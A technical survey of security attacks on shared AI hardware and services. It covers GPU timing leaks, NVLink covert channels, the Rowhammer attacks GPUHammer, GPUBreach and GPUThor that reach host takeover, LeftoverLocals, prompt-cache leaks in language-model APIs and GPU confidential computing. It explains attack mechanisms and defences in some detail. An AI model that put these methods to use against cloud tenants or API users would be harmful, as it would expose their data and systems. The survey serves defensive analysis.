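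On three consumer GPUs, the attack identified which of 20 neural networks a victim was training with an average F1 score of 94.4%, and which of 200 websites a victim was visiting with 92.8% accuracy. When other programs were also running on the GPU, the average F1 score for neural networks fell to 73.7%. It fell to 50% in the worst case, where the amount of background work had changed since the attacker trained the classifier.

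Giving every program turns of equal length would hide this pattern, but would waste time whenever a program had nothing to do. NVIDIA told the researchers that such leaks are hard to remove completely without a significant loss of performance, and advised customers with very sensitive work to use MIG or confidential computing. MIG stops this attack because its partitions don't take turns, but it exposes customers to the leaks between partitions.

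### Links between GPUs

Large AI models run on several GPUs that exchange data over NVLink. Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) showed in *NVBleed* that programs on different GPUs can communicate by slowing each other's traffic on a shared link. The covert channel sent about 70.6 kilobits per second with 4.8% errors, which gives a capacity of roughly 51 kilobits per second after accounting for the errors. They also found that NVIDIA's performance counters for the link included other users' traffic.

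They then tested whether the counters leaked between virtual machines on Google Cloud. A spy program in one machine identified which of 50 cartoon characters the other was drawing, with an F1 score of 88.6%, although the machines never communicated. But the researchers had created both machines inside a single rented virtual machine with four GPUs. The test therefore shows that the hardware can leak across a virtual machine boundary, but it doesn't show that Google ever connects different customers' GPUs. If providers follow NVIDIA's rule that different customers don't share NVLink, this attack is impossible between customers.

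The attack also needed an old driver that lets ordinary users read the counters, although a customer can often install one in their own virtual machine. The researchers tested two older GPUs, the P100 and V100, and left newer versions of NVLink for later work.

### AMD's partitions and Google's TPUs

Almost all of this research is on NVIDIA hardware. AMD's MI300X accelerator has a partitioning mode called CPX, which resembles MIG. Gu and colleagues had no AMD GPUs to test but sent AMD their findings. AMD investigated and said it would publish a notice advising customers to follow established practices against side channels. It did not tell the researchers whether barriers in one CPX partition affect another. TIMESLICE-SANDWICH says its method should also work on AMD and Intel GPUs, which also use time-slicing, but does not test it on them.

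Even less is known about Google's TPU accelerators. No one seems to have published a test of whether one customer's work on a TPU affects the timing of another's. Outside researchers found the leaks in MIG only after years of work on undocumented parts of NVIDIA's GPUs, so the lack of published attacks on AMD's partitions and Google's TPUs is only weak evidence that they isolate customers better than MIG does.

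## Rowhammer in GPU memory

Rowhammer in GPU memory can expose a neighbour's data, whereas the timing leaks between GPU partitions revealed only what kind of work the neighbour was doing. By July 2025, researchers had flipped eight bits on one NVIDIA workstation card. By August 2026, they could take control of the host computer from an ordinary GPU program, even with error correction turned on.

A group at the University of Toronto did most of the research on Rowhammer in GPU memory. Every successful attack targeted cards with GDDR6 memory, which is common in workstations and gaming PCs. Larger data-centre accelerators such as the A100 and H100 use HBM, which consists of stacked memory chips. Nobody seems to have flipped a bit in HBM from a GPU program.

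### GPUHammer

Rowhammer works only if a program activates a row often enough before the next refresh, which looked difficult on GPUs. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) studied the RTX A6000, a card with 48 gigabytes of memory. The card refreshes its memory every 23 milliseconds, and a read takes about four times as long as on an ordinary processor, so a single thread could activate rows only about 100,000 times between refreshes. The card's target row refresh seemed to track 16 rows in each bank, so an attack had to hammer at least 17 rows to get past it. That left fewer than 6,000 activations for each row, but even the weakest bit needed about 12,300 to flip.

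A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so the researchers divided the hammering among several groups of threads. They reached 393,000 activations across 24 rows, or about 16,400 per row. They spent 30 hours on each of four banks and found eight bit flips.

That was enough to ruin an AI model. A common format stores each of a model's weights in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for the exponent, which sets the scale, and ten for the digits. Changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768.

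In the test, the attacker and the victim took turns on the GPU and used a memory manager that immediately gives freed memory to the next program that requests it. The attacker freed the block with the weak bit, and the victim loaded its model there. One flip reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, an image-recognition model, from 80% to 0.02%. Accuracy fell to about 0.1% in four other models. The researchers tried 50 positions for each model and reported the worst damage, but after eight attempts the models had lost over 99% of their accuracy on average. Two other flips changed only a weight's digits and had almost no effect.

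### NVIDIA's first advice

NVIDIA published a notice on 9 July 2025. IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs* quotes NVIDIA as saying that the attacked card did not have system-level ECC enabled, and TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports that the company recommended turning it on. This was sound advice for that attack, because all eight bit flips were in different rows and ECC would have corrected each one.

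Lin and colleagues found that ECC slowed machine-learning programs on these cards by 3% to 10%. The check bits also take up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 of the A6000's 48 gigabytes.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that two unnamed cloud providers rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC disabled by default. On the cloud cards that the Toronto group used for its later GPUThor attack, customers couldn't turn ECC on.

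### GPUBreach and the GPU's page tables

GPUHammer could damage a neighbour's data but not read it, while GPUBreach could do both. GPUs keep their page tables in their own memory, and GPUBreach used a bit flip there to give the attacker control of a page table, as Seaborn and Dullien had done on laptops.

The hard part was getting a page table into a row with a weak bit. NVIDIA's driver stores page tables in 2-megabyte blocks and places the first one well away from users' data. The driver takes another block, from the same pool as the data, only when the first is full. Filling a block would require 256 gigabytes of data at the driver's usual page size, but Lin and colleagues found that they could make the driver use smaller pages, which reduced this to one gigabyte. They could detect when the driver was creating a new block from a delay in their own memory requests, which let them influence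 where it went.

They found 34 flips in six banks, of which nine were suitable. Finding a suitable flip took about three hours, but using it took only 17 seconds on average. The attacking program could then read and change anything in the card's memory, which the researchers used in several ways:

- They stole private keys from a program that used NVIDIA's library for post-quantum cryptography. Each key stayed on the GPU for about 0.6 milliseconds, too short a time to search the whole card, so they watched a few likely pages. They recovered the complete key in 44 of 1,000 attempts.
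- They copied weights from a running language-model server. Weights stay in memory for as long as the server runs, so timing is much less of a problem.
- They changed one instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. Five image-recognition models dropped from accuracies of 57% to 80% to about 0.1%, while their speed changed by less than 7%. Checking the weights for tampering would find nothing wrong, because the weights were intact.

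GPUBreach could steal model weights far faster than the timing channels between MIG partitions, which would need years to transmit a model with 70 billion weights. It copied 2 megabytes in at most 0.3 milliseconds. At that rate, copying a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights would take about two seconds.

The attack works when tenants take turns on a GPU or share it through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service. It doesn't work where vGPU software disables a memory feature the attack needs, such as when several virtual GPUs take turns on one card. The researchers list whether it works under MIG as unknown. MIG gives each partition its own memory channels, so two tenants should never have data in the same bank, and hammering one tenant's rows shouldn't disturb another's.

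### From the GPU to the host

An entry in a GPU's page table also records whether an address is in the GPU's memory or the host's. An attacker who controls the table can therefore point the GPU at host memory, and only the IOMMU can prevent this.

Two other teams showed in 2026 that if the IOMMU is off, an ordinary user can use Rowhammer on GPU memory to access all of the host's memory and so control the machine. According to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*, the GDDRHammer attack corrupts page tables, while GeForge corrupts the page directory, which points to them. Many Ubuntu Linux systems leave the IOMMU off by default.

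Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that GPUBreach, which became public days after the other two, works with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU then limits the GPU to the host memory that NVIDIA's driver has set aside for exchanging messages with it. GPUBreach stays within that memory and attacks the driver.

The driver trusts those messages because normally only the GPU's own management hardware writes them. Each message includes its length in blocks, and the driver copies the message into a 16-block buffer without checking its length first. If a compromised GPU changes the length to 17, the last block overwrites pointers stored next to the buffer. The driver later uses those pointers and writes a value to an address in the host's kernel, both chosen by the attacker. A few such writes are enough for the attacker to become root. The researchers found dozens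 of places where the driver used data from the GPU without checking it.

The IOMMU worked correctly throughout, but it doesn't check whether the values the GPU writes are safe for the driver to use. NVIDIA could fix this part of the problem in software by checking every value that comes from the GPU. The attack assumes that the attacker already knows where the host's kernel is in memory, which other side channels can reveal.

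As with the flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, the danger to other customers depends on where the software runs. If containers share the GPU, the driver runs on the host, so the attacker takes over the machine that all the customers share. The attack should stay inside the attacker's own virtual machine if the driver runs there instead.

The Toronto group reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. Google paid the researchers $600, far less than it paid for L1TF Reloaded.

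### GPUThor and the number of flips

NVIDIA's advice to turn on ECC was still sound after GPUBreach, because the attacks produced too few bit flips to put two in the same ECC codeword. That was no longer true after GPUThor in August 2026.

The earlier attacks hammered the rows next to their target no more often than the decoy rows that distracted target row refresh. On ordinary memory, Blacksmith had done much better by hammering the rows next to the target more often than the decoys. This was difficult on a GPU because it merges repeated requests for a row if they come from the same group of threads. Lin and colleagues found that requests from different groups, for different parts of the row, were not merged. They also worked out that target row refresh acted only about once every 72 refresh commands, and designed longer patterns to use the gaps. The rows next to the target then received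 up to 110,000 activations between refreshes, 6.6 times as many as in GPUHammer.

| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

The widely reported figure of 23,500 times more flips compares results from two different cards, in the first and last rows of this table. The A5000 is unusually prone to bit flips. When the researchers ran GPUHammer's patterns on it, they found 658 flips in four banks, compared with 22 on the A6000. When both attacks ran on the same card, GPUThor produced 143 times as many flips as GPUHammer on the A5000 and about 2,600 times as many on the A6000.

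With ECC off, the increase makes the attack much faster. Finding a usable flip on an A6000 and taking over the host took 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's patterns and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor's.

### What ECC can repair

NVIDIA doesn't publish the details of its error correction. Lin and colleagues inferred from the errors they caused on an A6000 that the card stores one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. The check byte lets the card repair one flipped bit and detect two.

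A smaller code of the same kind shows how this works. It has seven bits, numbered 1 to 7, and three of them are check bits. These are set so that combining the positions of all the 1s with ⊕ gives zero. An eighth bit makes the total number of 1s even.

- **One flip**, at position 5, makes the number of 1s odd, and the positions now combine to 5. The hardware flips bit 5 back.
- **Two flips**, at positions 3 and 5, leave the number of 1s even, but the positions combine to 3 ⊕ 5 = 6. The hardware can tell that two bits are wrong but not which two, since flips at 2 and 4 would also give 6. It reports an error that it can't correct.
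- **Three flips**, at positions 3, 5 and 7, make the number of 1s odd, and the positions combine to 3 ⊕ 5 ⊕ 7 = 1. This looks exactly like a single flip at position 1. The hardware "repairs" bit 1, records a successful correction, and leaves four bits wrong.

One check byte is slightly too small to do all this for 16 bytes of data. Its eight bits have 256 possible patterns, and a code that always distinguishes one flip from two can use at most 128 of them for single flips. The data and check byte together contain 136 bits, each of which needs its own pattern. NVIDIA's code must therefore either treat some double flips as single ones or differ from the researchers' reconstruction.

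### How often flips coincide

The four banks that the researchers tested on the A5000 hold 256 megabytes, or N = 16,777,216 words of 16 bytes. With ECC off, n = 94,389 bits flipped. If flips fall independently and are equally likely everywhere, the expected numbers of words with two and three flips are about

n² / 2N ≈ 265 and n³ / 6N² ≈ 0.5.

The researchers found 306 words with two flips and 2 with three. The count of words with two flips exceeds the first estimate partly because some banks are weaker than others. The weakest bank had 31,797 flips, and allowing for this raises the estimate to at least 276. Two words with three flips are too few to show whether flips tend to cluster. The raised estimate is close enough to the observed 306 to suggest that GPUThor defeats ECC mostly by causing many flips, without having to aim several at one word.

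The formulas also explain why ECC stopped the earlier attacks. Ten times as many flips produce about 100 times as many double flips and 1,000 times as many triple flips. At GDDRHammer's rate, the expected number of double flips in all 48 gigabytes of an A6000 is only 0.2. The two triple flips on the A5000 were in four banks, which make up about 1% of its memory. If the rest of the memory is similar, the formula predicts about 48 triple flips on the whole card.

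### Taking over a host with ECC on

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) states that the attack gains root on all four cards with ECC enabled. Lin and colleagues demonstrated this only on the A6000 in their laboratory. The other three cards were in the cloud, where the researchers couldn't enable ECC.

In four banks of the A6000, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one that it corrected wrongly. An uncorrectable error occurred about once an hour. Each one stops every program on the GPU until someone resets the card. If recovery takes 18 minutes, as one study of a large computing cluster found, a tenant who kept hammering could make the card unusable for about five and a half hours a day.

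The card also replaces a row with a spare after each uncorrectable error, but has only eight spares per bank. The A6000 reached a ninth error in one bank in less than 18 hours and then marked itself as faulty. The researchers point out that a dishonest owner could use this to claim a free replacement.

An attacker can also use an uncorrectable error to take over the host. The GPU stops programs about 10 milliseconds after detecting the error, but the attacker's program needs less than one millisecond to change the host's memory through the corrupted page table. This version works only with the IOMMU off, because the attack on NVIDIA's driver takes too long. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in suitable positions.

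The wrongly repaired error was more useful because the program could keep running afterwards. With it, the researchers ran the full GPUBreach attack and gained root access with both ECC and the IOMMU enabled. Preparation took four days and the attack less than two minutes. This result rests on a single triple flip, but the A5000's higher flip rate suggests that such errors would be easier to find on a more vulnerable card.

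ECC also helped the researchers find weak bits. The card lets ordinary users read its count of corrected errors, and a GPU kernel that normally finished in 4.5 milliseconds took 7.6 milliseconds if the card corrected an error during the run. ECCploit had used a similar delay on ordinary servers.

### NVIDIA's second notice

NVIDIA issued new guidance on 21 August 2026, four days before the GPUThor paper appeared. OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among research institutions, summarised the guidance for its members. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but no longer as a complete defence. It also advises customers to turn on the IOMMU and check that it works, use data-centre products where security matters more, monitor memory errors and unexpected resets, and review how they share GPUs. A driver update alone doesn't fully solve the problem.

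According to OSG, NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route to the host. The Toronto results support this for double flips, but for triple flips the protection depends on the driver, and the IOMMU didn't stop the attack.

A sudden rise in corrected errors is a good warning of Rowhammer, because hammering causes many of them before it causes a dangerous error. But the researchers found that the card's counter of corrected errors became unreliable after a few thousand and then almost stopped rising. The card also counts a wrongly repaired triple bit flip as an ordinary correction, and doesn't replace the row in response.

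NVIDIA could make these attacks harder without new hardware. Lin and colleagues proposed keeping page tables in a separate part of memory from users' data and checking the data that the driver receives from the GPU. Neither measure would prevent bit flips in a neighbour's weights. The researchers recommend preventing those with stronger error correction or a defence such as per-row activation counting, which would have to be part of future GPUs. Until then, a provider can avoid attacks between customers by giving each customer a whole card, at a higher price.

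### Which GPUs are at risk

Researchers have demonstrated bit flips on four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, and on one consumer card, the RTX 3060. All five use GDDR6 and belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which dates from 2020. The Schneier on Security page reports that GeForge flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060.

GPUThor flipped no bits on the A10, which is also an Ampere card with GDDR6, or on the laptop RTX 3080. It also flipped none on the newer L4, L40 and RTX 4090, or on the A30, which uses HBM. These tests covered only one gigabyte of memory on each card and used patterns developed for the A4000 to A6000. According to Lin and colleagues, NVIDIA indicated in its 2025 notice that its Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations might also be affected.

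The A100, which uses HBM2e memory, matters more to AI companies. GPUHammer caused no bit flips in the four memory banks it tested on an A100, and CyberInsider (2026) reports NVIDIA's statement that GPUThor's patterns caused none on HBM2e. But HBM is not immune to Rowhammer, since researchers using laboratory equipment have flipped bits in the older HBM2 after around 20,000 activations. GPUThor managed 110,000 activations on GDDR6. The A100 may have a better form of target row refresh, and error correction inside its memory chips may hide single flips.

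The Next Web repeats a report that the takeover could still work on the A100. Lin and colleagues argue only that the A100's error correction also can't reliably detect three flips in one word, so an attacker who caused a suitable triple flip could exploit it. Nobody has shown how to cause even a single flip on the A100. The A100 handles uncorrectable errors better because it can stop the affected program without interrupting other tenants' work.

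HBM3 and GDDR7, which newer accelerators use, also correct some errors inside the memory chip. Phoenix showed that similar correction in DDR5 didn't stop Rowhammer, but that is only indirect evidence about GPUs. The researchers planned to release GPUThor's code on 15 November 2026, which would make it easier for others to test these memories. As of early December, no successful attack on HBM or GDDR7 seems to have followed.

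## Data left in accelerator memory and shared prompt caches

Some accelerators have exposed data without the memory corruption that Rowhammer relies on, because the data stayed in the machine after its owner had finished with it. On several makers' GPUs, a program could read what the previous program had left in a small, fast memory. Language-model services also deliberately keep results from customers' prompts for reuse, and the resulting faster responses can reveal what another customer sent.

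### LeftoverLocals

Each compute unit in a GPU has its own local memory, which programs use as a scratchpad because it is much faster than the GPU's main memory. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) found in *LeftoverLocals* that some GPUs did not clear this memory between GPU kernels, so one user's kernel could read data left by another's.

*LeftoverLocals* (2024), published by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how two of the company's researchers tested for the leak. One program filled local memory with a known number, and another read local memory without writing to it first. They tested 11 devices from seven makers and found the number on devices from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Google then found the leak on some Imagination GPUs, although the researchers' own Imagination device had shown only zeros. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were not affected, and the researchers saw no leak on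 the Intel hardware they tested. NVIDIA may have dealt with the problem earlier, since previous research had found similar leaks on its GPUs.

The researchers demonstrated the attack on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. It has 84 compute units with 64 kilobytes of local memory each, so an attacker could copy about 5.5 megabytes at a time. The victim was chatting with a 7-billion-parameter language model with about 33 layers. Copying the local memory once per layer would give the attacker roughly 181 megabytes for each query.

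Most of this was fragments of large matrices, too incomplete to repeat the whole calculation. But it included around 80 megabytes of the model's weights, enough for the attacker to recognise which published model the victim was using and download it. The model's last layer needed only about 4 kilobytes of input, which fitted entirely in local memory. The attacker stole this input and ran it through the last layer of the downloaded copy to recover the reply one word at a time. Some words were missing, repeated or wrong, but the text was easy to follow.

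For the demonstration, the researchers replaced one of the chat program's matrix routines with a more typical one, which made the attack simpler. The method needs a model whose weights are public, and the attacker must be able to run programs on the same GPU while the victim is using it. Data leaked even between separate containers. Trail of Bits thought large cloud providers were probably safe because they rarely let customers share a GPU in this way, but could not confirm this from public documentation.

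### Clearing memory between users

When the researchers published in January 2024, the makers had got to different stages:

| Maker | Position in January 2024 |
|---|---|
| Apple | Fixed in its A17 and M3 chips; a MacBook Air with an M2 chip still leaked |
| Qualcomm | Fixed in new firmware for some devices |
| Imagination | Fixed in driver software released in December 2023 |
| AMD | Still affected, and considering what to do |

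Google also planned to include protections for AMD and Qualcomm GPUs in ChromeOS that month.

The fix is to overwrite local memory with zeros before anyone else's program can run. One driver for AMD GPUs already cleared the memory, but it used a separate GPU kernel, so an attacker's kernel queued between the victim's work and the clearing could read the data first. Trail of Bits therefore recommends that the GPU run the calculation and the clearing as a single step that nothing can interrupt.

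Application developers can make their own GPU kernels clear memory by writing zeros to it, though with some difficulty. A compiler may remove those instructions because nothing in the program reads the zeros. Much GPU code is also in libraries that developers can't easily inspect or change. Developers would be unlikely to learn of an attack, because GPUs don't record when a program reads memory it hasn't written to.

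### How prompt caching works

For each token in a prompt, a language model calculates sets of numbers called keys and values, which it reuses when processing later tokens. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) explains that a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts that start with the same text therefore have identical keys and values up to the first difference. In prompt caching, also called prefix caching, a service stores the keys and values from one prompt and reuses them for the matching opening of a later prompt.

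Reusing cached prompts saves money and makes replies start sooner. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested this on long AI agent tasks with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. With the best settings for each model, caching cut costs by 41% to 79% and the wait for the first token by 6% to 31%.

If the service shares one cache among all its customers, a fast reply can mean that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. The attacker draws the same inference as in Flush+Reload, but needs only an ordinary account and never runs a program on the victim's machine. Dividing the GPU into partitions wouldn't help, because the service's own software does the sharing. The leak can also reveal more than the timing leaks between partitions, which exposed the length of a prompt but not its words.

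Suppose a service takes 100 milliseconds to start any reply, plus 0.1 milliseconds for each token that isn't in the cache. An attacker has a leaked draft of a contract, 4,000 tokens long, and wants to know whether anyone is using the service to work on it. The attacker sends the draft followed by a 100-token question. These invented figures show how long the first token would take:

| What the cache holds | Tokens to process | Time to first token |
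|---|---|---|
| Nothing that matches | 4,100 | 510 ms |
| The whole draft | 100 | 110 ms |
| A version that differs from token 2,001 onwards | 2,100 | 310 ms |
| A version that differs in the first token | 4,100 | 510 ms |

A reply after 110 milliseconds shows that someone sent this exact draft, but not who sent it. Even if network delays vary by 30 milliseconds, the attacker is unlikely to mistake this reply for one that took 510 milliseconds.

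Finding unknown text is much harder. If the attacker knows the first 4,000 tokens and guesses the next one, a correct guess saves 0.1 milliseconds. To average 30 milliseconds of noise down to 0.1, the attacker would need about (30 / 0.1)² = 90,000 measurements of every guess. The first measurement also spoils later ones by putting the attacker's own guess in the cache.

### An audit of commercial services

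In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 companies that sell access to language models (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have sent. One account sent a prompt, and then a second account sent one with the same first 95%. The researchers collected 250 timings of the second account's prompts and, for comparison, 250 of entirely new prompts.

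To compare the two groups, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any time t, let F₁(t) be the share of possible cache hits that arrived by then, and F₂(t) the share of new prompts that did. The test finds the largest gap,

D = max [F₁(t) − F₂(t)].

For example, if 80% of the possible hits and 10% of the new prompts arrive within 300 milliseconds, D is at least 0.7. Without caching, both groups come from the same distribution, so D should be small. With 250 timings in each group, the probability of a gap of D or more by chance is roughly e^(−250D²). The audit required a probability below 1 in 100 million, so D had to exceed about 0.27.

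The test detected caching at eight companies. Seven of them shared a cache across customers: Microsoft's Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At Azure and OpenAI, the shared cache belonged to a model that turns text into numbers for search. The chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as both companies' documentation stated.

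The researchers reported their findings to the companies in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days to respond. At least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its shared cache before the paper appeared.

A service that passes this timing test may still have a cache. DeepSeek reported cache hits in its replies, but the audit found no difference in their timing. DeepSeek's own reports confirmed that it kept users' caches separate. Timing alone could not have confirmed this for the other companies where the audit detected nothing.

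Gu and colleagues could not recover whole prompts because they could not reliably detect a single extra matching token, and one wrong token ruins every later guess. They thought the extraction attacks others had simulated were unlikely to be a real threat yet, but that a form whose text is known except for a few private fields might be easier to attack.

### Recovering prompts from the order of replies

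Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, avoided the problem of tiny time differences by exploiting the order in which SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, serves requests. When requests are waiting, SGLang first serves the ones that match the most text in its cache, even if the difference is a single token, so a correct guess is served before the wrong ones. The attacker uses a second language model to suggest likely next words, sends many guesses at once along with filler requests that keep the queue full, and watches the order in which replies come back.

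In tests on one A100 GPU, the attack recovered 95% of prompts at least in part when the attacker knew nothing about them, 98% when the attacker knew the user input but not the template, and 99% when the attacker knew the template but not the user input. Without prior knowledge, the attack fully recovered only 56 of 180 prompts from one online marketplace.

Knowing the template greatly reduced the number of guesses the attacker needed. In a request for a diet and exercise plan, the attacker recovered the user's sex, age, weight and height in 60 guesses. Recovering one fragment of a question about the Frankish Kingdom took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it.

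The researchers tested the attack on their own server. When more than 200 simulated users were active, the server discarded old results sooner and the attack recovered shorter pieces of text. A public service spreads requests over many GPUs, so a guess may never reach the GPU that holds the victim's prompt. The researchers suggested that SGLang could give priority only to requests that match several more tokens, which would force an attacker to guess all of them at once. They reported the finding to SGLang's developers and three AI companies. Of those companies, only ByteDance had acknowledged it by the time of publication.

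Later work improved the guessing. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) tested a 2026 attack called OptiLeak, which also uses the order of replies. Within 10,000 guesses, it identified 68% to 82% of the sensitive tokens it targeted, depending on the model. One of the timing-only attacks they tested picked the right token from 467 possibilities 92% of the time on a model with 14 billion parameters, but only 6% of the time on one with 1.8 billion, because reusing results saves less time on the smaller model.

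A busy server hides the time difference between cache hits and misses. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas and Guarnieri (2026) found that the two became hard to tell apart on a 13-billion-parameter model as the load rose from 10 to 40 requests per second, because waiting in the queue took longer than the calculation that caching saved. But load is a weak defence, because an attacker can try again at a quieter time.

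### Resellers that merge their customers

Some customers reach language models through a reseller, which forwards their requests to many providers. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested one such reseller, OpenRouter, in late 2025. OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks all kept accounts separate when Fahey connected directly. Two customers using OpenRouter's default service could share a cache at all three, because OpenRouter used its own credentials and each provider treated them as one organisation. At Groq, every test request hit the other account's cache entry, compared with 4.8% at OpenAI. The providers again separated customers who supplied their own provider credentials. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not reply after Fahey gave it access.

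*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that in August 2026 one OpenRouter account could still detect another's prompts on 12 of 28 popular models. One model showed no sharing on the route tested, and the other 15 were untested or gave unclear results. The paper also found that none of five open-source programs for running a service like OpenRouter gave each customer separate provider credentials by default.

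Their attack used the number of tokens read from the cache instead of timing. Many providers report this number because they charge less for cached tokens. It is unaffected by network noise and can be exact to a single token. The leak effectively passes through the bill, which Lampson listed in 1973 as a way for a service to send out secrets.

On one commercial route, Sun and colleagues used the count to recover eight words in a row from their own test account. The attacker knew that each word was one of four candidates, so the secret had 65,536 possible values, or 16 bits. Sun and colleagues estimated that the same method would need 98,370 requests if there were 2,048 possible words at each position. They found no commercial service where they could reliably recover arbitrary text. The more realistic danger at present is therefore that an attacker could check whether someone has sent a known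 document.

### Separate caches and speed

In Yan and Zhang's tests, giving each customer a separate cache reduced the success rate of all three attacks to 1% or less. But the model then has to process the same prompt opening again for every customer. The median wait for the first token rose by 44% to 46% on the 14-billion-parameter model, and several-fold on the smallest model under heavier load.

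Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to add little cost, because different customers seldom send the same long opening. That is less true of AI agents, which put standard instructions and tool descriptions before every request. Sun and colleagues collected 17 such openings, ranging from 1,559 to 8,794 tokens, from the coding tools Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. In a simulation where every request began with such an opening, completely separate caches cost 2.3 to 3.1 times as much as a shared one. This was close to a worst case, since many ordinary chats have no long shared opening.

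Other defences try to keep the benefits of sharing. Pennas and Guarnieri's system detects when several users reuse the same text, and then stops them from sharing anything beyond it. It reused up to 70% more cached data than separate caches and reduced delays by up to 30%. Yan and Zhang's system keeps one shared cache. When it detects several different guesses after the same sensitive opening, it delays every reply to prompts with that opening until a cache miss would normally have finished. The GPU still avoids repeating the work, and replies to ordinary public prompts took only about 1.5% longer.

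Both systems respond to suspicious behaviour, so they offer less protection against an attacker who needs only one attempt. Yan and Zhang's normal settings let the first guess through without a delay, which could be enough to confirm that someone sent the leaked contract. Delaying replies also doesn't conceal reported token counts, so a provider would have to hide those and any discount that reveals them.

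Sun and colleagues propose sharing only text that the operator has confirmed is public, such as an agent's standard instructions, and keeping each customer's cache separate from the first private token onwards. In their simulation, this cost 1.7% to 2.5% more than a fully shared cache and exposed no private tokens. The protection depends on the operator marking the boundary correctly. The boundary also had to fall at the edge of a 128-token block, because the simulated cache reported matches in blocks of that size and would have leaked any private text in the same block as public text.

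Providers can keep customers' cache entries apart more easily than resellers can. vLLM, another common program for running language models, lets an operator do this by giving each customer a separate label. None of the providers that Sun and colleagues measured offered resellers a label with a security guarantee. OpenAI separates caches only by organisation, and Anthropic allows an organisation at most 100 workspaces. A reseller with more than 100 customers on a single Anthropic account therefore has to put some of them in the same cache.

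## Confidential computing on GPUs

A cloud customer has to trust the operator as well as the other tenants, because whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read every guest's memory. Confidential computing is meant to remove the need to trust the operator. The CPU encrypts a guest's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has, and the customer gets a signed report of the hardware and software in use. NVIDIA extended this to GPUs with the H100. In the *Release Notes* for its confidential container software, NVIDIA promises to protect models and data "on untrusted infrastructure". In 2025, however, researchers broke the CPU's part of this protection with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Intel and AMD replied that they had not promised to prevent such attacks.

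Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes confidential computing as a separation of roles in which one company runs the chip, another secures it, and the customer controls the data. A customer who rents a confidential H100 therefore relies less on the cloud provider and more on NVIDIA and on Intel or AMD. Outsiders can inspect little of NVIDIA's part. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found that only the GPU's kernel driver was open source. It reconstructs the rest from incomplete documents, experiments and informed guesses. The research team reported its security findings to NVIDIA.

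### Encrypted memory and links

The protection starts in the main processor, where Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create confidential virtual machines whose memory the hypervisor can't read or alter. The hypervisor still starts these machines and gives them processor time.

The GPU can't read this memory either, so it needs another way to receive data. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a white paper from the company, describe an area of ordinary memory called a bounce buffer, which other software on the host can see. The data moves through it as follows:

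1. The driver in the virtual machine encrypts the data and puts it in the bounce buffer.
2. The GPU copies the encrypted data into its own protected memory, decrypts it and checks that nobody has changed it.
3. When the GPU has finished, it encrypts the results and puts them in the bounce buffer for the virtual machine to collect.

The driver and the GPU agree on a key when they start up. They encrypt each message using the key and a number that changes each time, so sending the same data twice produces different ciphertext. Both sides count the messages, so if an attacker resends a recorded message, the GPU rejects it because the count no longer matches.

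The H100's successors close some of its gaps. This table's entry for Blackwell's own memory comes from *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). NVIDIA's white paper doesn't list that feature among Blackwell's new ones.

| Where the data is | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | Encrypted by the processor | Encrypted by the processor |
| Link between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
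| The GPU's own memory | Not encrypted, but blocked to outsiders | Encrypted |
| NVLink between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted |

The H100 doesn't encrypt its memory, but the memory chips are in the same package as the GPU. An attacker therefore can't simply unplug them and insert a device in between, which is how the attacks on main memory work.

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises up to 98% of normal speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* attributes the slowdown mainly to encrypted transfers and a delay each time a program launches a GPU kernel. Programs that mostly calculate on data already in the GPU should therefore slow down least. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt data directly on the link, without the bounce buffer, if the processor, firmware and drivers all support this.

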